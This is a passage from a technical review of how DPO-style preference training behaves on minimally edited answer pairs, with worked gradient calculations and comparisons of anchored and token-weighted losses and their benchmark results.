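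$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen answer's probability falls whenever the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$.

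The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8, their inner product is 1.2. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by −0.2$C$ and the rejected answer's by −1.05$C$, so both fall while the margin grows by 0.85$C$. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice. If the chosen gradient is longer, both answers can become more likely, which is a problem when training is meant to stop a model from giving unsafe answers.

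The effect also occurs with losses other than DPO's. Yuan and colleagues derive a similar condition for a family of margin-based losses, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adopts their general formula. Some of these losses loosen the condition by adding a term that supports the chosen answer. SimPO loosens it by dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, which helps when one answer is much longer than the other but does almost nothing for a minimally edited pair, whose answers usually have nearly the same length.

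### A one-token edit, position by position

To find out which tokens are responsible, Yuan and colleagues analyse two answers that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. They simplify the model drastically by training the logits directly instead of training a network. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities at some position are $s$, the gradient of $\log s_j$ with respect to the logits has the entry $1-s_j$ for token $j$ and $-s_k$ for every other token $k$. This gradient equals $e_j-s$, where $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. All the changes below leave out the common factor $C$.

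The gradients cancel for tokens before the edit, so the pair has no direct effect on them. Fodeh and colleagues point out that this is a drawback when the model assigns a low probability to a correct token in the shared prefix, because the pair does not directly raise that probability.

At the edit, the context is still the same, so both answers draw on the same probabilities. The chosen token $c$ contributes $e_c-s$ and the rejected token $r$ contributes $e_r-s$. The difference is $e_c-e_r$, which raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. The chosen token's log-probability changes by

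$$\langle e_c-s,\;e_c-e_r\rangle=1-s_c+s_r$$

This can't be negative. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.3, the gain is 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the rejected token's log-probability changes by −1.2. (Yuan and colleagues' theorem, as printed, has the last two signs reversed, which would give a gain of 1.2. The proof in their appendix has them right.)

After the edit, the answers have the same token again, but in different contexts. Let $s^+$ be the model's prediction after the right span and $s^-$ its prediction after the wrong one. The two gradients are $e_j-s^+$ and $e_j-s^-$, and the difference between them is $s^--s^+$. The shared token $j$ has dropped out. What remains is a push that moves the prediction after the right span toward the prediction after the wrong span. The log-probability of the token in the chosen answer changes by

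$$\langle e_j-s^+,\;s^--s^+\rangle=(s^-_j-s^+_j)-\sum_k s^+_k\,(s^-_k-s^+_k)$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and both answers continue with the first. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 after the right span, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after the wrong span. The push is then (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15). The first term of the formula is −0.3 and the sum is −0.255, so the change is −0.045. The same token in the rejected answer changes by −0.18.

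A loss of 0.045 is small beside a gain of 0.8, but the gain occurs once and the loss recurs at every such token. With 18 of them in the suffix, the chosen answer becomes slightly less likely overall:

| Part of the answer | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Edited token | +0.80 | −1.20 |
| 18 suffix tokens | −0.81 | −3.24 |
| Whole answer | −0.01 | −4.44 |

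The margin grows by 4.43, and 2.43 of that comes from tokens that are identical in the two answers.

The example also shows why the rejected answer has the larger effect on the suffix. The chosen token's gradient is (0.1, −0.05, −0.05) and the rejected token's is (0.4, −0.2, −0.2). They point in the same direction, but the rejected one is four times as long because the model gives that token a lower probability. DPO adds the chosen gradient and subtracts the rejected one, so the net update lowers the probability of the shared token.

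In the pens example, the push moves probability from the correct total, 43, to 41 even when the preceding line is correct. Most of the other words in the suffix, such as "broken" and "leaves", are about equally likely after either number, so $s^+$ and $s^-$ are nearly the same and the push has little effect on these words. A long suffix is therefore a risk mainly if many of its words depend on the edit. Comparing single steps, as Xu and colleagues do, keeps the suffix short.

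### The assumptions behind the falling suffix

Yuan and colleagues assume that the wrong span makes the shared token less likely and every other token at least as likely. They take this assumption from Pal and colleagues (2024), who saw chosen answers lose probability on pairs with a low edit distance. The assumption is reasonable if an editor introduces an error into an answer that the model wrote. The model produced the suffix after the right span, so on average the suffix should be less predictable after the wrong one.

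The effect can reverse when an editor repairs the model's own mistake but leaves the suffix as the model wrote it, because the suffix may well be more likely after the wrong span than after the right one. Swapping the two distributions in the example turns the change of −0.045 into a gain of 0.18 per token. The chosen answer then becomes more likely throughout, which can be harmful. Suppose the model had written 46 and then 41, and the editor changed only the 46. The chosen answer would contain the error that 48 pens minus 5 leaves 41, and the update would train the model to write it. The editor can avoid this by also correcting the total.

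The other assumption is easier to miss. The calculation applies the push from the wrong context in full to the prediction in the right context, as if both contexts used the same logits. With entirely separate logits, the shared token in the chosen answer would receive only its own upward push, and its log-probability would rise by 0.015. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the push that carries over. In the example, the change is

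$$0.015-0.06\,\kappa$$

so the token becomes less likely only if more than a quarter of the push carries over. If half does, the loss is 0.015 per token, and it takes 54 suffix tokens instead of 18 to cancel the gain at the edit.

In a real network, updates carry over between contexts because all contexts use the same parameters. A language model turns the context into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, which an output layer converts into logits. If only the output layer is trained, $\kappa$ equals $\langle h^+,h^-\rangle/\|h^+\|^2$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states after the right and wrong spans. Two contexts that differ by one token will often have similar hidden states, so a high $\kappa$ is plausible. Razin and colleagues find that the same kind of inner product matters when the hidden states are also trained, and they base a similarity measure, the CHES score, on it.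 For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states from different answers are positive. Some carry-over is therefore very likely, but it could still be too small to lower the suffix's probability.

The simplified model also leaves out carry-over between positions. The prefix contributes nothing to the update, but the update can still change the prefix's probability. Yuan and colleagues examine this for answers that differ only in their last token, with only the output layer in training, and warn that a long prefix makes the probabilities of both answers more likely to rise or fall together. In that setting, the log-probability of a prefix token that matches neither edited token changes in proportion to $s_r-s_c$, where $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the probabilities of the rejected and chosen tokens at that earlier position. Neither 48 nor 46 is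 likely where the answer has "boxes", so both probabilities are close to zero there. The effect on the prefix should usually be small unless the edited words could plausibly have come earlier in the answer.

### The edited token can fall too

In the calculation above, the edited token's probability always moves as intended. Yuan and colleagues prove the same for one-token answers when only the output layer is trained and the model initially gives several tokens equal probability. But Razin and colleagues saw the chosen token's probability collapse in one-token answers. The difference is that their models' hidden states could also change.

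The output layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

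Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, 1). The first coordinate stands for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state toward agreement, which favours "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, this movement changes their log-probabilities in proportion to +1.85, −0.15 and −1.15. The same training step also updates the output layer, which raises the probability of "No", so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

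This matters for minimal edits because they often replace a word with a closely related one. The numbers 48 and 46 probably have similar vectors, as do two neighbouring labels in a classification scheme. However, Razin and colleagues' experiment used a single prompt per run, whereas a dataset with many kinds of edit would push the hidden states in many different directions.

### Twenty nats on one token

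Another concern with minimal edits is that the whole margin has to come from a few tokens, which would be true even if the probability of the shared text didn't change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a loss of about 0.13 requires a scaled margin $\beta M$ of 2, so the log-ratios must add up to a margin of 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). If that margin is spread equally over 200 tokens, each one contributes 0.1 nats. A rejected token with a probability of 0.30 would fall to about 0.27, which hardly alters the model.

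If the answers differ in one token and the suffix contributes nothing, all 20 nats must come from that position. A chosen token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can contribute at most 0.69 nats, because its probability can't exceed 1. To contribute the other 19.3, a rejected token that starts at 0.3 has to fall to about one in 800 million. The loss is the same whether the 20 nats come from one token or 200, because $\beta$ is the same for every token, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

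Making 46 almost impossible is harmful only if the change carries over to problems where 46 is the right answer. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives some reason to worry that it could. DPO training of a model based on Mistral 7B greatly changed the probabilities of a small portion of the vocabulary, on average over a validation set. The portion was larger when training held the model less tightly to its reference. To illustrate how extreme the changes are, the paper uses an average difference of −10 nats, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. But the training pairs were ordinary ones, so extreme changes to a few tokens are not unique to minimal edits, and it isn't clear how much worse minimal edits make them.

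The two concerns also limit each other. The more of the margin the suffix supplies, as in the worked example, the less the edited token has to supply. If the suffix supplies none, the shared text does not lose probability, but the edited token has to supply the whole margin. A developer can also stop training long before the scaled margin reaches 2.

Fodeh and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that the update is too diluted. In their two datasets of JSON records, the tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up only 20.0% and 13.4% of the text, and they report that a visible share of DPO's update goes to punctuation and field names. However, counting tokens exaggerates the problem. According to *GAW-PO*, the size of a token's gradient with respect to the logits is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A label with a probability of 0.5 therefore contributes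 1, fifty times the 0.02 contributed by a bracket with a probability of 0.99.

### A test with four answer formats

Yuan and colleagues tested their analysis on GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019. Each prompt was a short social media message, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen answer labeled the message's sentiment correctly, and the rejected answer gave the opposite label. After some supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO separately on four formats. The examples below are for a cheerful message, and the rejected answer has "negative" in place of "positive".

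| Format | Chosen answer | Chosen answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Did not rise |

The theory predicts this pattern, and the gradients fit it too. In the single-token format, the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. In the formats with a suffix it was positive, and higher for the longer suffix. Yuan and colleagues also compared individual tokens in the last format. They found a negative inner product between "positive" and "negative", and cosines close to 1 for some of the words the two answers share. These high cosines are good evidence for carry-over between the two contexts, at least in this model.

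But the central condition failed to predict the result in the short-suffix and long-suffix formats. The chosen answer's probability should fall only if the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues note that it did not exceed this value in either format, so the chosen answers should have become more likely. Instead, they became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

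The fall in probability may have other causes. The formula describes plain gradient descent on one pair. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026), which derives the same kind of formula for single tokens, notes that training on batches of pairs changes the actual update, as does AdamW, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. The pairs in this dataset also conflict, since the chosen answer for a cheerful message is the rejected answer for a gloomy one. Razin and colleagues show that such conflicts can deepen the fall, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the single-token format has the same conflict and its chosen answers became more likely.

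The choice of suffix makes the experiment even harder to interpret. The theorem assumes that the wrong span makes the suffix less predictable, but there is little reason to expect that here, since "sentiment based on my judgement" follows "negative" as naturally as it follows "positive". The experiment therefore shows that adding shared text after an edit can make the chosen answer less likely, and that adding more lowers its probability further, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation.

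### Signs of drift in larger models

Two studies from 2026 used larger models and more realistic tasks. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to act as a therapist for autistic children, and in particular to stop affirming a child's mistakes or going along with a change of subject. GPT-4.1 generated 912 pairs of short replies in which one reply was a light rewrite of the other. Plain DPO changed the probabilities of the tokens shared by both replies more than did a version of the loss that gives those tokens less weight. It also shifted the model's probability of ending its reply at the right point. Both changes correlated with replies that ran on or repeated themselves.

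This fits the view that small edits lower the probability of shared text, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the two replies in each pair were only 37% similar on average, measured by edit distance. Plain DPO also substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the share of replies without it rose from 58–64% after supervised fine-tuning to 79–87% after DPO.

The JSON pairs that Fodeh and colleagues used are much closer. They trained six models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians, and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, plain DPO changed the main-label score by −5.1 to +3.4 points, with an average of −0.6. The average change for the finer sub-labels was +0.4. Fodeh and colleagues argue that correct labels can lose probability during training. If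 that happened here, the drop was rarely large enough to ruin the model's output. But plain DPO gained almost nothing on average, even though the pairs isolated the decisions it was supposed to learn.

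## The view that the loss must pick out the tokens

A preference pair shows where two answers differ, but the loss determines which tokens the update affects and whether it raises or lowers their probability. DPO sums over all tokens with equal weight, however similar the two answers are. Zhao and colleagues, among others, conclude that the loss itself should be changed. Some alternative losses add an anchor term, which keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling but doesn't pick out any tokens. Others give each token its own weight.

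### Anchoring the chosen answer

Write $R^+$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio and $R^-$ for the rejected answer's, so that the margin is $M=R^+-R^-$. To stop chosen answers from losing probability, Pal and colleagues devised a loss called DPO-Positive. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give it as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+-R^--\lambda\max(0,-R^+)]\big)$$

As long as the chosen answer is at least as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Once the answer falls below that level, the penalty multiplies its gradient by $1+\lambda$. The gradients on the shared prefix then no longer cancel, and the $\lambda$ copies left over raise the prefix's probability. Protecting the suffix is harder. In the previous section's example, the rejected token's gradient was four times as long as the chosen token's, so $\lambda$ would have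 to exceed 3 before the update stopped lowering the chosen token's probability. Because $R^+$ is summed over the whole answer, gains in the prefix can also switch the penalty off while the suffix keeps losing probability.

A simpler anchor adds the ordinary training loss for imitating the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The chosen answer's gradient now has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, DPO contributes 0.05 to this coefficient at the start of training and the added term contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows while the added term's stays constant, so most of the training on the chosen answer is imitation of both shared and edited text. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for several values of $\alpha$ and found that values of 0.1 or less didn't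 fix DPO's problem, while 10 moved the model far from its reference. Xu and colleagues apply a likelihood term only under a condition.

Their own loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. If $m$ is the share of the model in training, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+-\log(m\,e^{R^-}+1-m)]\big)$$

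The logarithm can't fall below $\log(1-m)$, however improbable the rejected answer becomes. At the recommended $m=0.5$, the rejected answer can therefore contribute at most 0.69 nats to the bracket. The bracket starts at zero, so if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, $e^{R^+}$ is at least $1-m$. The chosen answer then keeps at least half of its original probability, which DPO doesn't guarantee.

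In the one-token example that needed a margin of 20 nats, the chosen token could supply only 0.69 nats, and the rejected token had to supply the rest. Bounded-DPO caps both contributions, so nearly all of the remaining 18.6 nats would have to come from raising the probability of the shared text, which has nothing to do with the preference. Bounded-DPO thus removes the pressure to make 46 almost impossible, but replaces much of it with pressure to imitate the whole chosen answer.

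D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take a different approach in their two anchored losses, APO-zero and APO-down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\beta R^+)+\sigma(\beta R^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\beta R^+)-\sigma(\beta(R^+-R^-))$$

APO-zero is meant for chosen answers that are better than the model's own, so it raises their probability and lowers that of the rejected answers. APO-down is meant for chosen answers that are worse than the model's own, so it lowers the probability of both but lowers that of the rejected answers more.

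Under APO-zero, the chosen gradient has the coefficient $\beta\,\delta(\beta R^+)$ and the rejected gradient has $-\beta\,\delta(\beta R^-)$, where $\delta(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is 0.25 at zero and shrinks in both directions. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the first step is DPO's step at half the size, and APO-zero gives the chosen answer no protection until the log-ratios have separated. If the chosen answer has then lost 5 nats and the rejected one 25, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the chosen coefficient is more than three times the rejected one in magnitude. This agrees with what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw on held-out pairs, where DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and only later like APO-down.

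The same algebra gives the direct effect of each loss on a token in the shared prefix:

| Loss | First step | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None |
| DPO-Positive | None | Up while the chosen answer is below its starting probability, otherwise none |
| DPO plus likelihood term | Up | Up |
| Bounded-DPO | Up | Up |
| APO-zero | None | Up if the rejected answer has moved further from the reference than the chosen one, down if it has moved less |
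| APO-down | Down | Down |

APO-down looks like a poor choice for edited pairs because it makes the model less likely to write the text both answers share. With CLAIR's revised answers as training data, even its best checkpoint scored 1.05 points below the untrained model on MixEval-Hard, and its 18 checkpoints averaged 5.22 points below. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the chosen answers being better than the model's own, and that may well be a sufficient explanation.

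The comparison of APO-zero with DPO is better evidence about anchoring. At their best checkpoints, APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on CLAIR, by 3.3 on the Stronger Preferred pairs and by 0.65 on the pairs the model wrote itself, and lost by 0.3 on the pairs from other models. The anchor helped most on CLAIR's revised pairs, as expected if shared text is a weakness of DPO. But GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers only in CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, the two datasets with the largest gains, so the quality of those answers probably accounts for some of the difference.

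Anchors bring modest gains on ordinary pairs. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. DPO scored 25.3, the likelihood term 26.0, DPO-Positive 26.5 and Bounded-DPO 27.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO led DPO by 1.6 points and DPO-Positive was slightly worse than DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. In a separate run of 100 passes over 1% of the data, all three anchors raised the probability of the chosen answers, which DPO lowered, but the likelihood term pushed that probability toward 100% and moved the model far from its reference.

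### Masking the shared text

None of these losses distinguishes the edited token from its neighbours. To do that, a loss needs a weight for each token:

$$M_w=\sum_t w_t^+\rho_t^+-\sum_t w_t^-\rho_t^-$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives DPO. A token in the shared prefix has the same gradient in both answers, so its net coefficient is $w_t^+-w_t^-$. The prefix's gradient cancels only if the loss gives each prefix token the same weight in both answers.

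The crudest option is a mask that sets the weight of every token outside the edited span to zero. The suffix then contributes nothing to the update, but the whole margin has to come from the edited tokens.

A developer can get the same result as a masked loss without changing the loss. If a pair has one edited span, both answers can be cut off right after it. Only the shared prefix and the span remain, and the prefix cancels in DPO, so the margin and gradient are identical to those of the masked loss. The strongest version of this view, that no pair can localize credit by itself, is therefore wrong for single edits. The view is more convincing when an answer contains several edits, or when nobody knows which differences matter.

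Sometimes people do know which tokens matter. The developers of the Ling language models masked all tokens except those that concern format. This kind of mask doesn't need an edited pair, only a rule for recognizing the relevant tokens. Format is one of the few properties for which that rule is easy to write.

Yuan and colleagues propose a more general mask in Sparse Preference Optimization, with a regularizer that favours keeping only a few tokens. They do this because the gradients of two whole answers can have a large positive inner product even when the gradients of individual tokens have small or negative ones. In a minimally edited pair, the tokens with negative inner products are most likely the edited ones, so a sparse mask should keep them. The regularizer doesn't guarantee this, though, since a sparse mask can still keep the wrong tokens.

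### Training on the replacement alone

In November 2026, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained without rejected responses. They wanted reasoning models to obey instructions about how to reason, such as to think in Chinese or avoid commas. The model in training writes a response, and an editor (a script for simple rules, GPT-5 for the rest) finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. The corrected spans average fewer than two tokens.

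The loss is cross-entropy on those spans:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid s)$$

where $y^\star$ is the replacement and $s$ is everything before it. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the rest of its own text close to those of the starting model.

At the edited position, cross-entropy lowers the logit of every alternative to the right token, while DPO lowers only the logit of the mistake. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.5, the wrong one 0.3 and a third token 0.2. Using the logit calculation from the previous section and leaving out the step size, cross-entropy changes the log-probabilities of the right and wrong tokens by +0.38 and −0.42, compared with +0.8 and −1.2 for DPO. Cross-entropy also has a natural stopping point, since its loss is zero once the right token is certain, and it never needs to drive the wrong token's probability down to one in 800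 million.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B as percentages. The first column is compliance with the kinds of instructions used in training, the second is compliance with new kinds, and the third is accuracy on olympiad mathematics without such instructions.

| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating whole corrected responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
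| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edited spans, fixed dataset | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edited spans, new edits during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows are some of the best evidence for the view that localization belongs in the loss. Both models trained on the same corrected responses, but changing the loss raised compliance from 40% to 87%. Without the second term in the loss, compliance was still 85%, but compliance with new kinds of instruction fell from 68% to 30%. So localizing the correction taught the model to follow the trained instructions, and much of the transfer to new ones came from holding the surrounding text in place.

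Scale may explain part of the gap between the two rows. If ten of a response's 2,000 tokens are corrections, they account for 0.5% of the loss when the model imitates the whole response, but for all of the correction term in the localized version. Weighting the corrected tokens more heavily might have closed some of the gap without a mask. The experiment also compares two ways of imitating, so it doesn't show how DPO would have done. Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO version, which contrasts the replacement with the model's original span and has no suffix, but did not test it.

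### Should reward be concentrated or spread out?

Masking assumes that a few tokens carry the preference and that training should concentrate on them. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly the opposite premise. In its ideal dataset, every token of a chosen answer has the same expected reward, and every token of a rejected answer shares a lower one. Every token would then matter equally, so DPO's equally weighted sum over tokens would be correct.

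Their argument is about noise in the token rewards, which they treat as random. They bound the chance that the chosen answer's average reward is no higher than the rejected answer's, and the bound grows as token rewards vary more widely. By this standard, a minimally edited pair does very badly. For example, suppose both answers have 18 tokens and rewards can vary over a range of width 1. If every chosen token is better by 0.5 on average, the bound is about 0.01. If only one token is better by that amount, the bound is 0.99, which gives almost no assurance that the chosen answer has the higher average reward.

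But the bound treats the two answers' rewards as separate draws. In a minimally edited pair, the prefix tokens and their context are identical, so their rewards are equal and cancel in the comparison. If the suffix tokens are also about equally good in both answers, the difference at the edit remains, with little noise for the bound to describe. The premise of Liu and colleagues is reasonable for separately written answers but is a weak objection to edited ones.

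In practice, since no dataset is ideal, they correct for uneven rewards with weights. They estimate each token's reward from two models with opposite preferences, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, and set

$$w_t=\exp\Big(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

with $\mu=1$ for chosen tokens and $\mu=-1$ for rejected ones. The clamp limits the estimate to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Chosen tokens therefore get weights between 0.61 and 4.48, and rejected tokens between 0.22 and 1.65. The most effective way to obtain the two models was to run DPO once on the data and once with the labels swapped. The weights thus come from credit assignment that plain DPO has already done, at the price of two extra training runs.

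Applied to a minimally edited pair, these weights would, unusually, cause training to change the probabilities of tokens in the shared prefix. A prefix token with an estimated reward of 1 gets a weight of 2.72 in the chosen answer and 0.37 in the rejected one, so training raises its probability. Training lowers the probability of a prefix token with a negative estimate. The pair itself gives no information about which prefix tokens are better, so these changes would depend on what the two models had learned from other pairs.

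When Llama-2-7B was trained on safety data with the estimated weights, a classifier judged 96.7% of its responses safe, compared with 74.9% for equal weights and 21% for random ones. The comparison with equal weights is informative, but the random control seems badly designed. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the two clamp limits. Taken literally, that means a quarter of them were negative, so training would have pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. When *GAW-PO* reran the method on mathematics, coding and reasoning, its advantage over DPO was much smaller, at 0.32 points.

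### Weights that change during training

Zhao and colleagues object to any weights fixed in advance. They tracked the size of each token's log-ratio during a DPO run and found that most of the tokens with the largest values early on were no longer among the largest at the end. In a run of their own method, Se-DPO, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight at the start were still in it at the end.

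Se-DPO begins with a period of plain DPO, because all the log-ratios start at zero and carry no information. It then recomputes each token's weight at every step from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's entropy at that position, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. The theory treats each log-ratio as a noisy estimate of a true reward. To minimize the noise in the margin for a given amount of signal, a token's weight should be proportional to the size of its reward divided by the variance of the noise. In practice, a small neural network learns to map the log-ratio size and entropy to a weight, and the weights in each answer average 1.

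In a minimally edited pair, a prefix token has the same log-ratio and entropy in both answers. Its two weights therefore differ only through the averaging, and the prefix almost cancels out. The edited tokens should soon have the largest log-ratios and get more weight. However, the network trains on the same loss as the model, so it learns whatever mapping enlarges the margin, which need not be the one that finds the cause of the preference.

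Extra weight on the edited token would reduce the 20-nat change needed. If the token's log-ratio counts five times, a change of 4 nats is enough. Zhao and colleagues describe a larger weight as letting the model move further from the reference model at that token, but their formula for the token reward implies that it keeps the model closer. *GAW-PO* also interprets a weight of $w_t$ as changing $\beta$ to $\beta w_t$.

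With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs labelled by one of two reward models, Se-DPO had a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version with fixed weights. This supports the claim that weights should change. But the same model's score on MT-Bench, the multi-turn benchmark, fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the 7.9 it had before any preference training. Given that loss, the ten-point gain on AlpacaEval is hard to interpret as better credit assignment.

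### Matching tokens across the two answers

AAO, a method from 2025 that *GAW-PO* describes, compares each token with the tokens of the other answer and gives a lower weight to those with a close match. It can fail on minimal edits because it compares the tokens' input embeddings, which are the same in every context. If an edit turns "50 − 42" into "42 − 50", every token has a perfect match, and AAO would give a lower weight to the tokens that make the calculation wrong. The numbers 48 and 46 might also count as a close match. In the comparison on mathematics, coding and reasoning, AAO scored half a point below DPO, though its thresholds were fixed by hand instead of learned.

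Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, match tokens by position. They argue that most token-level methods still model a preference between whole answers and only redistribute it across tokens. Their method, TBPO, assumes a preference at every step. For example, it assumes that the chosen answer's tenth token, given its first nine, is preferable to the rejected answer's tenth token, given that answer's first nine. Because the two contexts differ, the formula includes a correction at each position that depends only on the contexts. If the chosen answer is already in a better state, the correction reduces the credit its next token gets.

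That correction addresses the suffix problem more directly than any other method here. The word "pens" is in a better context after 48 than after 46, but the word itself doesn't cause that difference. The assumption makes no sense in the prefix, where the token and the context are identical on both sides, so neither can be preferable. The positions also stay aligned only if the edit leaves the length unchanged. Replacing "48" with "about 46" would shift every later word by one position, so each would be paired with the wrong word in the other response.

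### Weights from gradients

*GAW-PO*, from October 2026, has the most thorough tests of any weighting method here. It gives a smaller penalty to rejected tokens whose gradients point the same way as the chosen answer's. The method computes all of its weights before training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters, a low-rank adapter, to the frozen starting model. The method measures gradients only with respect to these, because gradients for every token over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
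2. For each pair, add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. Call the result $g_{\text{pair}}$.
3. Average these sums over the whole dataset to get $g_{\text{global}}$.
4. Score each rejected token by the larger of its gradient's inner products with these two directions: $s_t=\max(\langle g_t^-,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\langle g_t^-,g_{\text{global}}\rangle)$.
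5. Convert the scores in each rejected answer to weights: $w_t=\sigma(-s_t/\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|)$.

Training then proceeds as in DPO, with each rejected token's log-ratio multiplied by its weight. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. Forward-mode differentiation computes the inner products for all tokens of an answer in a single pass, without storing each token's gradient. Even so, computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

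The last step confines the weights to a narrow range. Dividing by the largest absolute score puts every score between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$ and $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. *GAW-PO* describes conflicting tokens as keeping weights closer to 1, but none can exceed 0.73. Every rejected token loses at least 27% of its penalty, and no token's penalty is more than 2.7 times another's in the same answer. The average weight was 0.489, so the method roughly halves the penalty on the rejected answer and concentrates what is left on some tokens.

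The experiments used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, the OLMo 3 model before its preference training, and about 209,000 of the preference pairs its developers had released. Across 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02. GAW-PO did best on 8 of the 11, with its largest gains in reasoning and coding. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.8, below DPO's 33.3 and the starting model's 31.5.

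In that comparison, the weighted model trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO with $2\times10^{-6}$. In a second experiment, both methods used the higher rate and $\beta$ varied from 0.2 down to 0.002. They behaved similarly when $\beta$ was large, and the gap became pronounced only at 0.01 and below. The learning rate may therefore explain some or all of the 0.97-point difference.

The method stands out at low values of $\beta$. At 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. *GAW-PO* also includes two controls at this setting. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

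| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| All 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

A single constant thus recovers most of the benefit. Choosing the tokens adds 2.1 points, and more than half of that comes from one coding benchmark. A variant with gradient-based weights, which replaced the dataset average with two cluster averages, scored only 63.0 on that benchmark, so the gain there depends on details of the method.

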